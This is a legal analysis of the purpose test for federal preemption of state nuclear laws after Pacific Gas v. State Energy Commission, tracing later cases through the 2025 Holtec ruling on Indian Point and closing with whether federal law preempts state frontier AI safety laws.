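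California's 1976 vote is an example of mixed motives. Tarlock (1983), in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, wrote that legislators intended the bills to reduce popular support for Proposition 15 by offering a more moderate alternative. A legislator who voted for the moratorium mainly to defeat the initiative may not have cared much about either radiation or electricity rates. The public campaign also mixed economic and safety arguments. According to *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative*, the initiative's opponents argued that nuclear plants would bring jobs and that federal regulation had so far prevented any deaths from nuclear power.

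White accepted this objection and gave it as a reason not to look into California's true motive. It is a serious problem for the actual-motive reading of his test, but a much smaller one for the avowed-purpose reading, under which a judge need not decide which legislators were sincere. The judge must still decide whose statement counts as the state's, and in 1983 the Court relied mostly on one committee of one house. The objection has no force under the most lenient reading, which requires only that a nonsafety rationale exist.

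Another reason to avoid searching for motives is that judges may find the ones they prefer. Wiggins (1979), in *Federalism Balancing and the Burger Court*, argued that preemption cases had come to depend on judges' own views about the proper balance between state and federal power. If that is right, ambiguous evidence like California's would leave judges plenty of room to choose a motive that fits those views.

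### The same law with opposite results

Another objection is that courts preempt state laws to protect a federal program from interference, and a law interferes through its effects. Two moratoriums with the same operative words affect the program in the same way, so courts should uphold both or strike down both. Under the purpose test, a court could uphold one and strike down the other because the legislatures had different motives.

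This leaves open whether the two laws should be upheld or preempted. Blackmun would uphold both. By contrast, a 1982 comment in the *Minnesota Law Review* argued that because California's law affected radiation safety, federal law should preempt it.

Defenders of the test can reply that Congress itself made purpose relevant in section 274(k). If a statute distinguishes between state laws by their purpose, a court that treats two identical laws differently is only applying the statute. This is a good reply, but it does not fully support White's rule. As White recognized, the subsection only keeps section 274 itself from displacing economic regulation (210). White had to infer from the Act as a whole that every state decision based on radiation is void.

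A second reply is that two identical bans may affect the federal program differently. A state that bans plants as too dangerous publicly disputes the NRC's judgment about safety, while a state that bans them as too expensive does not. Blackmun accepted that a safety ban might "highlight a State's perception" that plants were not safe enough, but he denied that this would interfere with federal efforts to make them safer (227, note 3). Readers who think Congress meant to protect the NRC's standing as the only judge of nuclear safety will probably side with White, while those who think Congress protected only the NRC's control over how plants are built and run will side with Blackmun.

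The objection applies to the actual-motive and avowed-purpose readings. It does not apply to the lenient reading, because under that reading both laws would be outside the occupied field.

### A reward for careful drafting

If a law's validity depends on the reason a state gives for it, states will learn to give an acceptable reason. Officials who fear radiation can still pass the moratorium and say they did it because of cost. The test then changes little except the wording of state laws, and it invalidates only the laws of states that are candid or badly advised.

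Tarlock, a law professor who agreed with the result in *Pacific Gas*, made this criticism most sharply. He wrote that the Court had given states a "draftsman's roadmap" and that White had "stitched together random quotations from well-crafted state legislative history." In the student note *State Power and Preemption in the Nuclear Energy Field*, Steven Goldberg also agreed with the result, but warned that states could now expand their authority by "using economic purposes as a pretext for safety regulation." Goldberg thought this would work because the Court would not look at the legislative history of state laws. That is not quite right. White relied on a committee report, but he declined to ask whether it gave the legislature's real motive.

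States had begun to adjust even before 1983. Goldberg described *Northern States*, the 1971 decision against Minnesota's discharge limits, as a signal to states to turn to problems other than radiation from nuclear plants. California's committee wrote its report five years later, so its members had good reason to stress economics whether or not it was their main concern, though the timing does not show that they were insincere.

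In reply to the charge of pretext, White said that states could halt construction anyway by refusing individual plants on economic grounds. A court that searched hard for pretext would also put honest economic decisions at risk. Almost any state that considers a nuclear plant will have residents and legislators who fear it, and if utilities could overturn the state's decision by quoting a few of their speeches, its traditional authority over electricity would mean little.

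White's other reply was that Congress could correct a state that misused its authority. Congress can change the limits of state authority, but it may expand them, as it did in 1992. In 1986 and 1990 the NRC issued policies to classify some slightly radioactive solid waste as "below regulatory concern," which would have let utilities dispose of it without special controls and stopped states from regulating the disposal. Many states objected. *Global Benefits Versus Local Concerns* (Reilly 1995) recounts that Congress revoked the policies in the Energy Policy Act of 1992 and allowed states to regulate, "on the basis of radiological hazard," any waste that the NRC later exempted.

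Reilly considered this a political concession to the states and called it the only case in which Congress let them regulate nuclear matters expressly for safety. But the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments had already let states limit radioactive emissions. Still, the 1992 law helps White's argument. Congress can change the division of authority when it wants to, and can do so in words that refer to a state's purpose. It has not overturned California's moratorium in the 43 years since the decision, perhaps because it is content with the moratorium, or only because passing any federal law is difficult.

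Tarlock thought the Court might also limit what states could achieve through careful drafting by no longer taking them at their word. In *Raymond Motor Transportation v. Rice* (1978), a case about state limits on truck length, it had refused to accept that a claim of safety was enough to justify a burden on interstate commerce. A court could be equally skeptical about claims of economy. But that would require judges to ask what the state really wanted, which White had tried to avoid.

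The drafting objection applies to the avowed-purpose reading. A court looking for the actual motive could sometimes detect one that a well-written preamble conceals. Under the lenient reading, a state does not need a preamble.

### Costly because dangerous

Tarlock concluded that "there is in reality no distinction" between economic and safety regulation. Nuclear waste is expensive to dispose of because it is radioactive. If it were harmless, a utility could send it to an ordinary landfill and would never have to close a plant for lack of storage. California's economic concern therefore depended on a safety problem.

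Lowering a safety requirement usually lowers costs too, as the NRC's low-level waste policy illustrates. The agency wanted to make it cheaper to dismantle old plants, so it proposed declaring some of the waste safe enough to need no special treatment.

Reilly gave an example in which a state affects safety while regulating only cost. The NRC may order a plant to make an improvement regardless of expense. The utility pays for the work and asks the state to let it recover the money through higher rates. State regulators can refuse if they think the spending was imprudent, even though the NRC considered the improvement necessary. Such refusals, called prudence disallowances, cost some utilities several hundred million dollars in the late 1970s and 1980s. A utility that expects a disallowance has a reason to resist the NRC's next request.

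Reilly criticized the moratorium itself because California had set no cost above which nuclear power would be unacceptable. Instead, the state had presumed that a plant without a permanent disposal site was too expensive. Reilly thought this "privileges California's ideas about what safety procedures are necessary" over the NRC's.

The best reply is that one fact can raise both a safety question and an economic one. A bank that refuses a mortgage on a riverside house is worried about its money, even though the money is at risk only because the house may flood. The bank does not have to decide whether the house is safe to live in. Similarly, California could accept the NRC's view that spent fuel was safe in pools and still worry about the cost of plants closing when the pools were full.

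Courts have also separated cost from safety within federal regulation. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it sets the minimum level of "adequate protection" for the public, but may consider it when deciding whether to require more. Judge Williams, who wrote separately, thought this unwise because a very expensive safety rule could close plants and leave society worse off, and Reilly agreed. Their criticism is about policy and does not show that judges cannot tell cost from safety.

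The reply is less convincing when the cost comes from the safety harm itself. Suppose a state bans nuclear plants because a meltdown would bankrupt it. Its stated purpose is economic, but it has to judge how likely a meltdown is, which the NRC has already done. White did not say whether such a purpose would count as a nonsafety rationale. If it does, a state can present any fear of radiation as a financial concern. If it does not, courts need a way to separate the cost of an accident from the cost of closing a plant, and the opinion does not provide one.

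This objection applies to all three readings, because each requires a court to separate safety reasons from nonsafety reasons. A legislator who thinks waste is a financial risk because it is dangerous has a motive that fits both categories. A state can give the same reason in a preamble, and under the lenient reading a lawyer can always restate a danger as a cost.

Reilly also believed that the Supreme Court had abandoned the distinction within a year. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court held that federal law did not bar a state-law award of $10 million in punitive damages for a laboratory worker's contamination with plutonium, even though punitive damages are meant to change how a company behaves. The Court admitted a "tension" between exclusive federal safety regulation and state damages but decided to tolerate it, so Reilly overstated the decision's meaning in calling it a clear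 acknowledgment that the distinction was meaningless.

### A comparison that no regulator makes

Blackmun took his last objection largely from Wiggins. The NRC asks whether a nuclear plant is safe enough, but it does not compare the plant's dangers with those of coal or hydroelectric power. The state chooses among energy sources, but under White's rule it may not refuse nuclear power because of radiation. That leaves the comparison to the utility that wants to build the plant.

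Blackmun applied White's argument about a regulatory vacuum to the choice between different kinds of danger. If courts should not assume that Congress left the economics of nuclear power to the utilities, it is not obvious why they should assume that Congress left the utilities this choice.

Blackmun quoted Wiggins, who wrote in 1979 that it would be ironic if utilities escaped state oversight of the decision likely to affect the most people for the longest time (225). Judge Enright struck down the moratorium that year, and the criticism fits his ruling better than White's. Under White's ruling, states may still refuse a plant on economic grounds and choose "the type of generating facilities to be licensed" (212), but they may not count radiation against the plant.

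Congress may have wanted that. If every state could decide for itself how much radiation risk to accept, a utility with the NRC's approval would have little idea whether it could build. Reilly quoted a House report on the 1959 amendments that expressed doubt that any state would soon be ready to handle the technical side of nuclear safety, but that was a judgment about states in 1959. The choice between the risk of a rare accident and the certainty of air pollution is also not purely technical, and it is less clear why a federal licensing agency should make it better than a state, particularly an agency that does not compare the two.

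Reilly identified a different gap, which is that a state refusing a nuclear plant counts its own costs and fears, while much of the benefit, such as lower greenhouse gas emissions, goes to people elsewhere. Reilly wanted Congress to preempt state nuclear regulation altogether so that a federal body could weigh costs and benefits for the whole country.

The objection is strong against the actual-motive and avowed-purpose readings. But under the lenient reading, a state can compare the dangers itself and then defend its decision on economic grounds.

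Tarlock and Reilly both rejected the distinction between cost and safety, and both wanted Congress to settle who decides. They disagreed about what courts should do in the meantime. Tarlock thought courts should presume in favor of the states when federal policy is unsettled, leaving the industry to persuade Congress to act. Reilly thought Congress had already chosen to promote nuclear power in 1954 and the Court should have protected that choice. Tarlock also wrote that Blackmun would sustain state safety regulation in general, but Blackmun defended only the power to refuse plants.

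### The moratorium after fifty years

The moratorium is still in force in 2026 because the federal government has not found a permanent place for spent fuel. In August, the legislature passed a bill to study partly lifting it (Penn, *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, 2026). The bill directs the Energy Commission to examine whether advanced reactor designs could meet the state's needs cost-effectively and help it reach its 2045 goal of fully clean electricity. It does not exempt small or advanced reactors from the ban. On September 30, Governor Gavin Newsom signed legislation on assessing nuclear power, along with bills on fusion energy (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry*, 2026).

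Opponents of new reactors now object mainly to their cost. Penn quotes Bob Keefe of the advocacy group E2, who called solar, wind and batteries "the cheapest, fastest-to-deploy power there is." Keefe and others say new reactors cost billions of dollars, usually exceed their budgets and would raise electricity rates that are already the highest of any state except Hawaii. Opponents also raise concerns about safety and waste storage.

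These arguments are economic, but they differ from California's 1976 argument about full storage pools. Penn reports that spent fuel has long stayed at the plants and that lawmakers now worry much less about it. San Onofre, in southern California, closed in 2013 because of costs related to replacing its steam generator, not for lack of storage. In 1995, Reilly cited reports that most reactor sites could safely hold their fuel for another century.

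A critic could say that a law really based on the storage problem would have been repealed or revised once the problem proved manageable. The moratorium's survival is weak evidence of pretext, because legislatures often leave old laws alone and a utility with no permanent disposal site still cannot know what disposal will cost. White also asked about the rationale for "enacting" the moratorium (216), so the reasons people give for keeping it 50 years later are at most indirect evidence.

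White answered the utilities in part by saying there was no sign that California utilities were planning nuclear plants in other states. That answer looks weak now, because California utilities own part of Palo Verde, a nuclear plant near Phoenix that was already under construction in 1983. Fear of radiation at home explains a ban on only the plants inside California somewhat better than fear of high bills does. But California cannot decide what Arizona allows on its own land, and California's Public Utilities Commission could deal with the cost of plants elsewhere by other means.

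State officials still talk about nuclear safety. In September 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed letters opposing changes to federal nuclear regulation. *Bonta signs letters opposing nuclear regulation changes* (Hanna, 2026) quotes him as saying the Trump administration was "more concerned with corporate interests than the health and safety of the American people." The letters were not about the moratorium, and a state may comment on federal rules. But if California reenacted the moratorium, a utility arguing that the law's actual motive should count would quote statements like this one. A court following the avowed-purpose reading would look first at what the legislature had said when it passed the new law.

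## How later courts changed the test

Courts no longer apply White's purpose test on its own. In September 2025, in *Holtec International et al v. The State Of New York*, federal district judge Kenneth Karas struck down a New York law on radioactive discharges even though he accepted that it had an economic purpose, the same conclusion that had saved California's moratorium. Karas took the current rule from *Pacific Gas* and three later Supreme Court decisions, which limited when purpose matters and added a separate question about how a state law affects nuclear safety decisions.

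### Damages that deter unsafe conduct

The first of the three cases, *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), concerned plutonium contamination and came nine months after *Pacific Gas*. The company argued that White's opinion had already settled the dispute. It reasoned that the punitive damages were meant to deter conduct that involved radiation hazards, so the award fell within the field that White had closed to the states. This argument was hard to fault as an application of the purpose test.

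White, now writing for a majority of five, rejected it. He found that Congress had assumed people injured in nuclear incidents could use state-law remedies "in whatever form they might take." Much of the evidence came from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped what nuclear companies had to pay after an accident. A cap on liability makes sense only if injured people can sue, and in 1957 they could only under state law.

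After *Silkwood*, a state law aimed at radiological safety could survive only if it was a law of damages. White relied on what Congress had thought about compensation for injuries, so the decision does not help a state defend a statute or regulation. Minnesota's limits on radioactive discharges would still be void, although a Minnesota jury could award punitive damages against a company whose discharges had injured someone.

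### The addition of an effect test

*English v. General Electric* (1990) changed the test. Vera English, a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained about safety violations and lost her job. She sued General Electric under state law for intentionally causing her emotional distress, and the company argued that federal law preempted the claim.

Justice Blackmun, who had objected in 1983 to judging motives, wrote for a unanimous Court. He said that a state law's purpose defines one part of the occupied field and its "actual effect on nuclear safety" defines the other. A law falls within the second part if it has "some direct and substantial effect" on the decisions that builders and operators of nuclear facilities make about radiological safety levels.

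Blackmun took this from White's statement that a state rule on building or operating a plant would be void regardless of its purpose. He extended the idea to all kinds of laws, including general ones that do not mention nuclear power. He also set a threshold, because almost any law that costs a nuclear company money might have some remote influence on safety. English's claim survived both parts of the test. North Carolina's law on emotional distress had nothing to do with radiation. The prospect of paying damages might change how a company treats employees who complain, but the Court thought this effect was too indirect.

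Lower courts have since applied the effect test to laws that were not aimed at radiation. Karas collected several examples. A pilot arrested after flying a glider near a nuclear plant could not sue the plant's operator for negligently reporting the flight to police. A worker could not use Minnesota's disability law against a plant operator that had treated him as an alcoholic, because NRC rules required the operator to ensure that people with free access to protected areas were trustworthy.

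A state law must pass both parts of the test to survive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (2011).

*English* partly resolves the complaint that identical laws can have opposite results. If two laws directly change how operators handle radiation, both are now preempted, whatever the legislatures wanted. The complaint remains valid for moratoriums, which stop a utility from building a plant but do not change how safely it must build one. California's interim storage rule, whose validity the Court did not decide in 1983, is more vulnerable. Even with an economic purpose, it would be preempted if a court found that having to keep space free for the reactor core directly affected a utility's safety decisions.

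### A law with two purposes

White had not said how a court should treat a law with both a forbidden and a permitted purpose. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem under a different statute in *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992). Illinois required hazardous waste workers to complete training, pass an examination and hold a license. Where a federal workplace safety standard exists, a state may regulate the same issue only under a federally approved plan, and Illinois had none. The state argued that its licensing laws protected the public as well as workers.

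Five justices held that the laws were preempted despite their second purpose. Justice O'Connor wrote that a law which directly, substantially and specifically regulates workplace safety is a workplace safety law, even if it also protects other people. She cited *English* to show that a law's effects matter and *Perez* to show that a legislature's professed purpose is not decisive. General laws such as traffic and fire codes would not be preempted, because they treat workers like everyone else.

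A state that adds "and to protect ratepayers" to a rule on radiation doses would probably lose under the reasoning in *Gade*. But the workplace statute in that case has no equivalent of section 274(k), and the decision also depended on what the Illinois laws did. It is less useful for judging a moratorium that legislators supported because of both radiation and cost. Such a law may have no direct effect on safety levels, so a court would have to decide the case based on the law's purpose.

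### When the record defeated the stated purpose

The Supreme Court upheld the state's position in *Pacific Gas*, *Silkwood* and *English*. Lower courts have been more willing to rule against states, and two appeals court decisions show how.

In the first case, a group of utilities planned to store spent fuel on the Utah reservation of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians. Utah passed laws that required the county to plan for the site's effects on health, required the operator to provide money to cover possible accidents, and gave state officials control over road access. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Utah and several neighboring states, struck them down in *Skull Valley Band v. Nielson* (2004). It found that the text of the planning rules dealt with radiological safety. It also rejected Utah's argument that, under the Supreme Court's decisions, preemption depended on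 exactly how much a state law cost a nuclear operator.

White had left open whether a state can treat the cost of a nuclear accident as an economic concern in its own right. Utah's rules on accident costs raised that question, and the economic argument did not save them. The decision does not rule out every law based on accident costs, but it makes such a law hard to defend on nonsafety grounds.

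The second case concerned Vermont Yankee, a nuclear plant that Entergy owned and operated in Vernon, Vermont. State laws barred the plant from running or storing new spent fuel after March 2012 without the legislature's approval. Vermont gave reasons other than safety, including its need for power and the economic impact of long-term waste storage. Entergy sued. According to *Vermont Yankee*, an article from Louisiana State University's energy law journal, the district court held a trial without a jury and concluded from the legislative history that the real motives differed from those in the statement of purpose.

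The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin*, in an opinion by Judge Christopher Droney (2013). The legislative record, which Karas later quoted, contained unusually frank remarks. One was "Okay, let's find another word for safety." In another, a speaker said that "only the feds are allowed to think of safety issues" and that "we carefully don't use that word here." The court found that these remarks were part of a "consistent effort" by the people who drafted and passed the law "to obfuscate the record" with statements that they thought would satisfy *Pacific Gas*.

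White had used the legislative record to support California's stated purpose and gave little weight to contrary evidence, but the Second Circuit used Vermont's record to reject that state's stated purpose. It refused to "blindly accept" what the state said and repeated the warning from *Perez* that Judge Enright had quoted against California in 1979.

The evidence explains part of the difference. White said the evidence in California was open to more than one interpretation, while Vermont's legislators had said what they were doing. White also argued that an inquiry into motive would be pointless because a state could refuse each new plant on economic grounds anyway. That argument was weaker in Vermont. Vermont Yankee already existed, and its owner intended to sell the power on the wholesale market, where federal regulators oversee prices, so the state had fewer economic reasons of its own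 for closing it.

Even so, *Entergy* is hard to reconcile with the avowed-purpose reading. The Second Circuit asked what had actually motivated the legislators and whether radiological safety was their "primary purpose." In that court, at least, a law with mixed motives fails if safety was the main reason and survives if it was a lesser one.

The decision also changed the incentive that Tarlock had criticized. A well-drafted preamble is no longer enough, but legislators can respond by speaking more carefully in committee. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, the court saw a "poorly veiled attempt" to end nuclear power in Vermont because of public concern about safety and the environment. The decision's impact is probably limited to nuclear power, according to the same commentary, because *Pacific Gas* controlled the outcome.

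### Three opinions in 2019

In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court could not agree on whether courts should look for motives at all. A company wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit, which held 119 million pounds of ore at Coles Hill, Virginia, but the state had banned uranium mining.

To produce uranium, a company first digs out the ore, then mills it by crushing it and extracting the uranium with chemicals, and must then store the radioactive leftovers, called tailings. The NRC regulates milling and tailings, but not conventional mining on private land, because its authority under the Atomic Energy Act starts only after the ore is out of the ground.

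The company argued that Virginia had banned mining to keep out milling and tailings, not to address mining safety, because the state disagreed with the NRC about how to make milling and tailings safe. The district court had dismissed the case early, and Virginia had offered no other reason for the ban. So the justices had to decide whether a forbidden purpose could invalidate a state law on an activity that the federal government did not regulate. Six said it could not, but they split evenly over the reasoning.

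Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Kavanaugh, thought that field preemption generally depends on "what the State did, not why it did it." Like the critics of *Pacific Gas*, he pointed to the mixed purposes of individual legislators, and he added that a judge who guesses at their hidden wishes may undo the compromise that allowed the law to pass. He also thought that inquiries into legislative purpose endangered federalism and individual liberty, and that courts should not undertake them unless a statute clearly required it.

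He left *Pacific Gas* in place but read it as a case about the construction of nuclear plants, which the federal government had always regulated exclusively. He distinguished examining a state's purposes closely when its law came near core federal powers from doing so when the law was far from them. In his view, section 274(k) did not change this because it concerns only the activities that section 274 discusses, and mining is not one of them.

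In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren*, Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, agreed with Justice Gorsuch that the federal government did not regulate private uranium mining and that Virginia's reason for banning it was therefore irrelevant. She declined to join his discussion of the dangers of investigating motive because the case did not require it. She read section 274(k) as limiting the preempted field to state laws that apply to federally licensed activities and are "driven by concerns about ..." California's law had concerned the construction of a power plant, so she found it unsurprising that the Court had asked why the state passed it.

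The federal government, supporting the company, had called the mining ban a pretext for regulating milling and tailings. Ginsburg replied that the ban set no safety standards for either. The ban made both much less likely in Virginia, but she did not think this brought it within the field preempted by federal law.

Chief Justice Roberts dissented, joined by Justices Breyer and Alito. He said the lead opinion had rejected an argument nobody had made, since everyone agreed that states could regulate the safety of mining. The parties disagreed about whether a state could use that power to control milling and tailings indirectly. He wrote that the Atomic Energy Act forbids state laws with the "purpose and effect" of regulating a preempted field. In 1983 White had thought it necessary to look beyond the text of California's law for its rationale, and had upheld the law because he found one unrelated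 to safety. Virginia had offered no such rationale, so Roberts thought the company should win, at least at that stage.

Gorsuch, Ginsburg and Roberts disagreed about what California's moratorium regulated. Gorsuch and Ginsburg treated it as a law about plant construction, and so close to the center of federal authority. Roberts treated it as a law that, on its face, regulated something outside the preempted field, as Virginia's did. White's opinion supports Roberts, because White placed the moratorium outside the rule that voids state regulation of construction whatever its purpose. Gorsuch's and Ginsburg's reading makes it harder to explain why the moratorium survived.

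However, Gorsuch and Ginsburg have the better argument on the result. Under Roberts's approach, a company could challenge a state law on almost any subject, from road weight limits to water use, by arguing that the state secretly wanted to keep a nuclear business out. A state could also avoid his rule fairly easily by offering a nonsafety rationale, the same weakness critics saw in *Pacific Gas*.

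No single rationale from the case binds lower courts, because none had the support of five justices. In that situation, courts follow *Marks v. United States* (1977) and treat the narrowest position taken by justices who agreed with the result as the holding. Gorsuch and Ginsburg agreed that a state's purpose is irrelevant when its law regulates an activity that the Atomic Energy Act leaves alone. Gorsuch's broader criticism of motive inquiries had only three votes. Ginsburg and Roberts both accepted that purpose sometimes matters, but they disagreed about when, and Roberts's view does not count toward the holding because he dissented.

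The votes are also a poor guide to what the Court would do next, because two of the justices who cast them have since been replaced. Justice Barrett succeeded Justice Ginsburg, who died in 2020, and Justice Jackson succeeded Justice Breyer, who retired in 2022.

### Radioactive water in the Hudson

New York's dispute with Holtec shows how lower courts have applied these decisions. Holtec is dismantling Indian Point, a closed nuclear plant on the Hudson River. The work leaves water containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that no practical treatment can remove. The plant released such water into the river throughout its operation, and Holtec planned to release the rest. The estimated radiation exposure from the plant's liquid discharges is about one-thousandth of the federal limit.

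In February 2023 State Senator Peter Harckham introduced a bill with the heading "Prohibition against radiological pollution." His supporting memorandum mentioned drinking water and health risks as well as property values. Three months later he and Assembly Member Dana Levenberg introduced new bills with memoranda about the economy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the resulting bill in August. The law forbids discharging any radiological substance into the Hudson in connection with decommissioning a nuclear plant. The legislature's findings refer to real estate values and economic development, but not to health.

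Holtec sued in April 2024. Karas adopted a two-part test that a federal court in Minnesota had worked out in *Williams v. BHI Energy* (2023). Under the first part, a state law that regulates a "core activity," meaning one that section 274(c) reserves to the NRC, is void only if the state enacted it to address nuclear safety. The second part is the effect test from *English*, which applies whether or not the law regulates a core activity.

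This rearranges White's questions, since a state law that regulates construction for economic reasons now passes the first part of the test. The outcome should usually be the same, because such laws fail the effect test. For example, the cement makers' rule on containment walls has no safety purpose, but it directly affects a decision about radiological safety.

Holtec first had to show that New York's law touched a core activity. It dropped its argument about construction and operation, and Karas held that the Hudson is not an "ocean or sea," which ruled out the provision on disposal at sea. But section 274(c) also covers nuclear material that is hazardous enough that disposing of it requires an NRC license. New York argued that the water was too weakly radioactive to be a hazard. Karas rejected this because the provision applies whenever disposal needs a license, even if a particular discharge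 is within the limits. The law therefore touched a core activity, and he turned to the legislature's purpose.

Following *Entergy*, Karas examined the legislative debates rather than simply accepting the statute's economic findings. Both sponsors had said repeatedly in the debates that the law was about economic harm, and Harckham told the Senate that it was "not about the health." But the sponsors also admitted that the economic harm would come from public fear of radiation. Levenberg said that people's perceptions were tied to what they believed could happen to them if they swam or boated in the river.

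Holtec argued that this made the economic purpose a disguised safety purpose. Karas disagreed, saying that acknowledging the connection did not "poison" the legislators' motives, and he declined to search further for which motive came first. He called the question a "close call" but could not conclude that the legislature had acted with an impermissible primary purpose.

Tarlock had argued that costs arising from a danger cannot be separated from the danger, and Karas's ruling partly answers that argument. A homeowner can lose money because buyers are afraid of the river, even if their fear is unjustified. A state can respond to that loss without claiming that the NRC's limits are wrong.

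Karas's treatment of the February bill is less convincing. Holtec said that the bill had become the final law and revealed the law's real purpose, while New York denied the connection. Karas declined to infer anything from the bill, comparing it to Proposition 15 and citing cases against relying on later legislative history or on proposals that did not pass. But the February bill came before the law, and the same senator sponsored both. If the question is what motivated the legislators, it is relevant that the sponsor replaced a health bill with an economic one within three months.

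He also had to explain why New York should fare better than Vermont, since legislators in both states were trying to satisfy *Pacific Gas*. He said New York was trying to "thread a needle" that it believed the decision had created, while Vermont had hidden its real concern behind other reasons. This difference may be real, but courts can detect it mainly when legislators talk openly about hiding their reasons.

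New York still lost under the effect test. It argued that Holtec had other safe ways to dispose of the water. The options raised included mixing it with clay and removing it by truck or train, keeping it in vented tanks, and letting it evaporate. Karas answered that the test in *English* concerns a law's effect on an operator's decisions about safety levels, and that Holtec did not have to prove that the law made anyone less safe. The law ruled out a disposal method that federal regulators accepted, so Holtec would have to investigate the alternatives, choose one, make sure it complied with NRC rules and carry it out. Karas considered that effect direct and substantial.

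This reading is broad, since nearly any state restriction on radioactive material will force an operator to make new choices. The case for applying *English* here is still fairly strong, because a ban on one way of disposing of radioactive water affects safety decisions much more directly than a lawsuit by a dismissed employee does. But if other courts read the effect test this way, purpose will rarely save a state law that restricts how an operator handles radioactive material.

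New York appealed to the Second Circuit in October 2025 (Goldberg 2025, *NY Appeals Ruling That Nuke Discharge Law Is Preempted*). The court had not yet heard oral argument on June 23, 2026 (Engineering News-Record, *Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict*). *Why Nuclear Licensees Must Watch 2nd Circ.'s Holtec Review* (Averbach 2026) frames the issue as whether a state can ban a discharge even if the operator follows its NRC license. The court could affirm on the effect test without discussing purpose. If it finds the effect too small, it will have to decide whether *Entergy*'s close examination of legislators' motives survived *Virginia Uranium*.

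A similar dispute is under way in Massachusetts, where the owner of the closed Pilgrim plant wants to release radioactive water into Cape Cod Bay. The owner lost an appeal there in September 2026 (Barnes, 2026, *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water*). Under Karas's approach, the provision on disposal at sea, which did not cover the Hudson, would probably apply to Pilgrim.

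### The test in 2026

*Pacific Gas* is still good law, but a court now has to read it together with the later decisions. For a state law that affects nuclear facilities, the questions are roughly these:

1. Does the law regulate an activity that the Atomic Energy Act leaves to the states, such as uranium mining on private land? If so, the legislature's purpose does not matter. Six justices agreed on this in 2019.
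2. If the law regulates an activity that Congress reserved to the NRC, or comes close to doing so, was its purpose to protect against radiation? If so, it is void. In the Second Circuit a court looks for the primary purpose and may reject the state's explanation if the legislative record consistently contradicts it. The Supreme Court accepted California's explanation on much less scrutiny, and has not said which approach is right.
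3. Does the law have a direct and substantial effect on the decisions of builders or operators about radiological safety levels? If so, it is void whatever its purpose, even if it does not regulate an activity reserved to the NRC.
4. Does the law conflict with federal law in some other way? If so, it is void. State damages for radiation injuries remain available under *Silkwood* unless they create such a conflict.

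For a state moratorium on new nuclear plants, the second question is still likely to decide the case. A moratorium whose preamble cites safety would probably fail, but one whose preamble cites cost would probably survive unless its legislative record looked like Vermont's. A challenger could also invoke the third question and cite *United States v. Manning* (2008). In that case the Ninth Circuit struck down a Washington law on hazardous and radioactive waste, partly because it would have effectively closed a federal waste site for a long time. But that site already existed and the federal government ran it. The California moratorium that the Supreme Court upheld applied to plants that no one had built.

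## Whether federal law occupies, or would occupy, the field of AI safety

A court could not use the purpose test from *Pacific Gas* to strike down California's frontier AI law, because Congress has not reserved AI safety to the federal government. Justice White could distinguish moratoriums by their purpose only because he had already found that Congress had reserved nuclear safety. Where Congress has not reserved a subject, a state may legislate on it for safety, economic or other reasons, and a preamble about mass casualties does not make the law preempted. The effect test from *English* has the same limit, since it measures a state law's effect on decisions within a field that Congress has occupied.

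### No occupied field in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute reserving AI safety to the federal government. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23. LegiScan's tracking page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

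The nearest thing to federal safety regulation of AI models has come from export controls. On June 12 the Trump administration used them to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI explains that this was in practice an order to withdraw the model from the public. He also thinks the government was using powers not designed with frontier AI in mind. If that is right, the export statutes are poor evidence of the "clear and manifest purpose" that *Rice* requires before a court will find that Congress has displaced the states.

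Export controls could still conflict with a state law in a particular case. If a state required a developer to publish a technical detail that federal law barred it from exporting, the developer could not obey both laws. The state's requirement to publish that detail would be void, but the rest of the state law would stand.

### What the president can do without Congress

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission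 to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make developers alter truthful outputs.

The order does not displace any state law by itself. A president who wants to override a state needs authority from the Constitution, a treaty or a federal statute. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to review the convictions of certain Mexican nationals so that the United States would comply with an international court's judgment. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that the instruction did not bind Texas.

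Agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only on subjects that Congress has authorized them to regulate. A disclosure standard from the Federal Communications Commission could therefore preempt state law only if a communications statute gives the agency power over the training and testing of AI models, which is doubtful. The Federal Trade Commission can state its view of the law, but a policy statement does not bind a court.

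The task force has the same problem, because a lawsuit must rest on existing law. The executive order suggests three grounds: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. If the Justice Department or a company pleaded field preemption against California's, New York's or Illinois's frontier AI law, it would have to name the statute by which Congress had occupied the field. An interstate commerce claim wouldn't require such a statute, but it would depend mainly on whether the state is favoring its own businesses or burdening trade too heavily. A concern for safety would help the state defend its law against that claim, whereas under *Pacific Gas* the same concern would make the law invalid.

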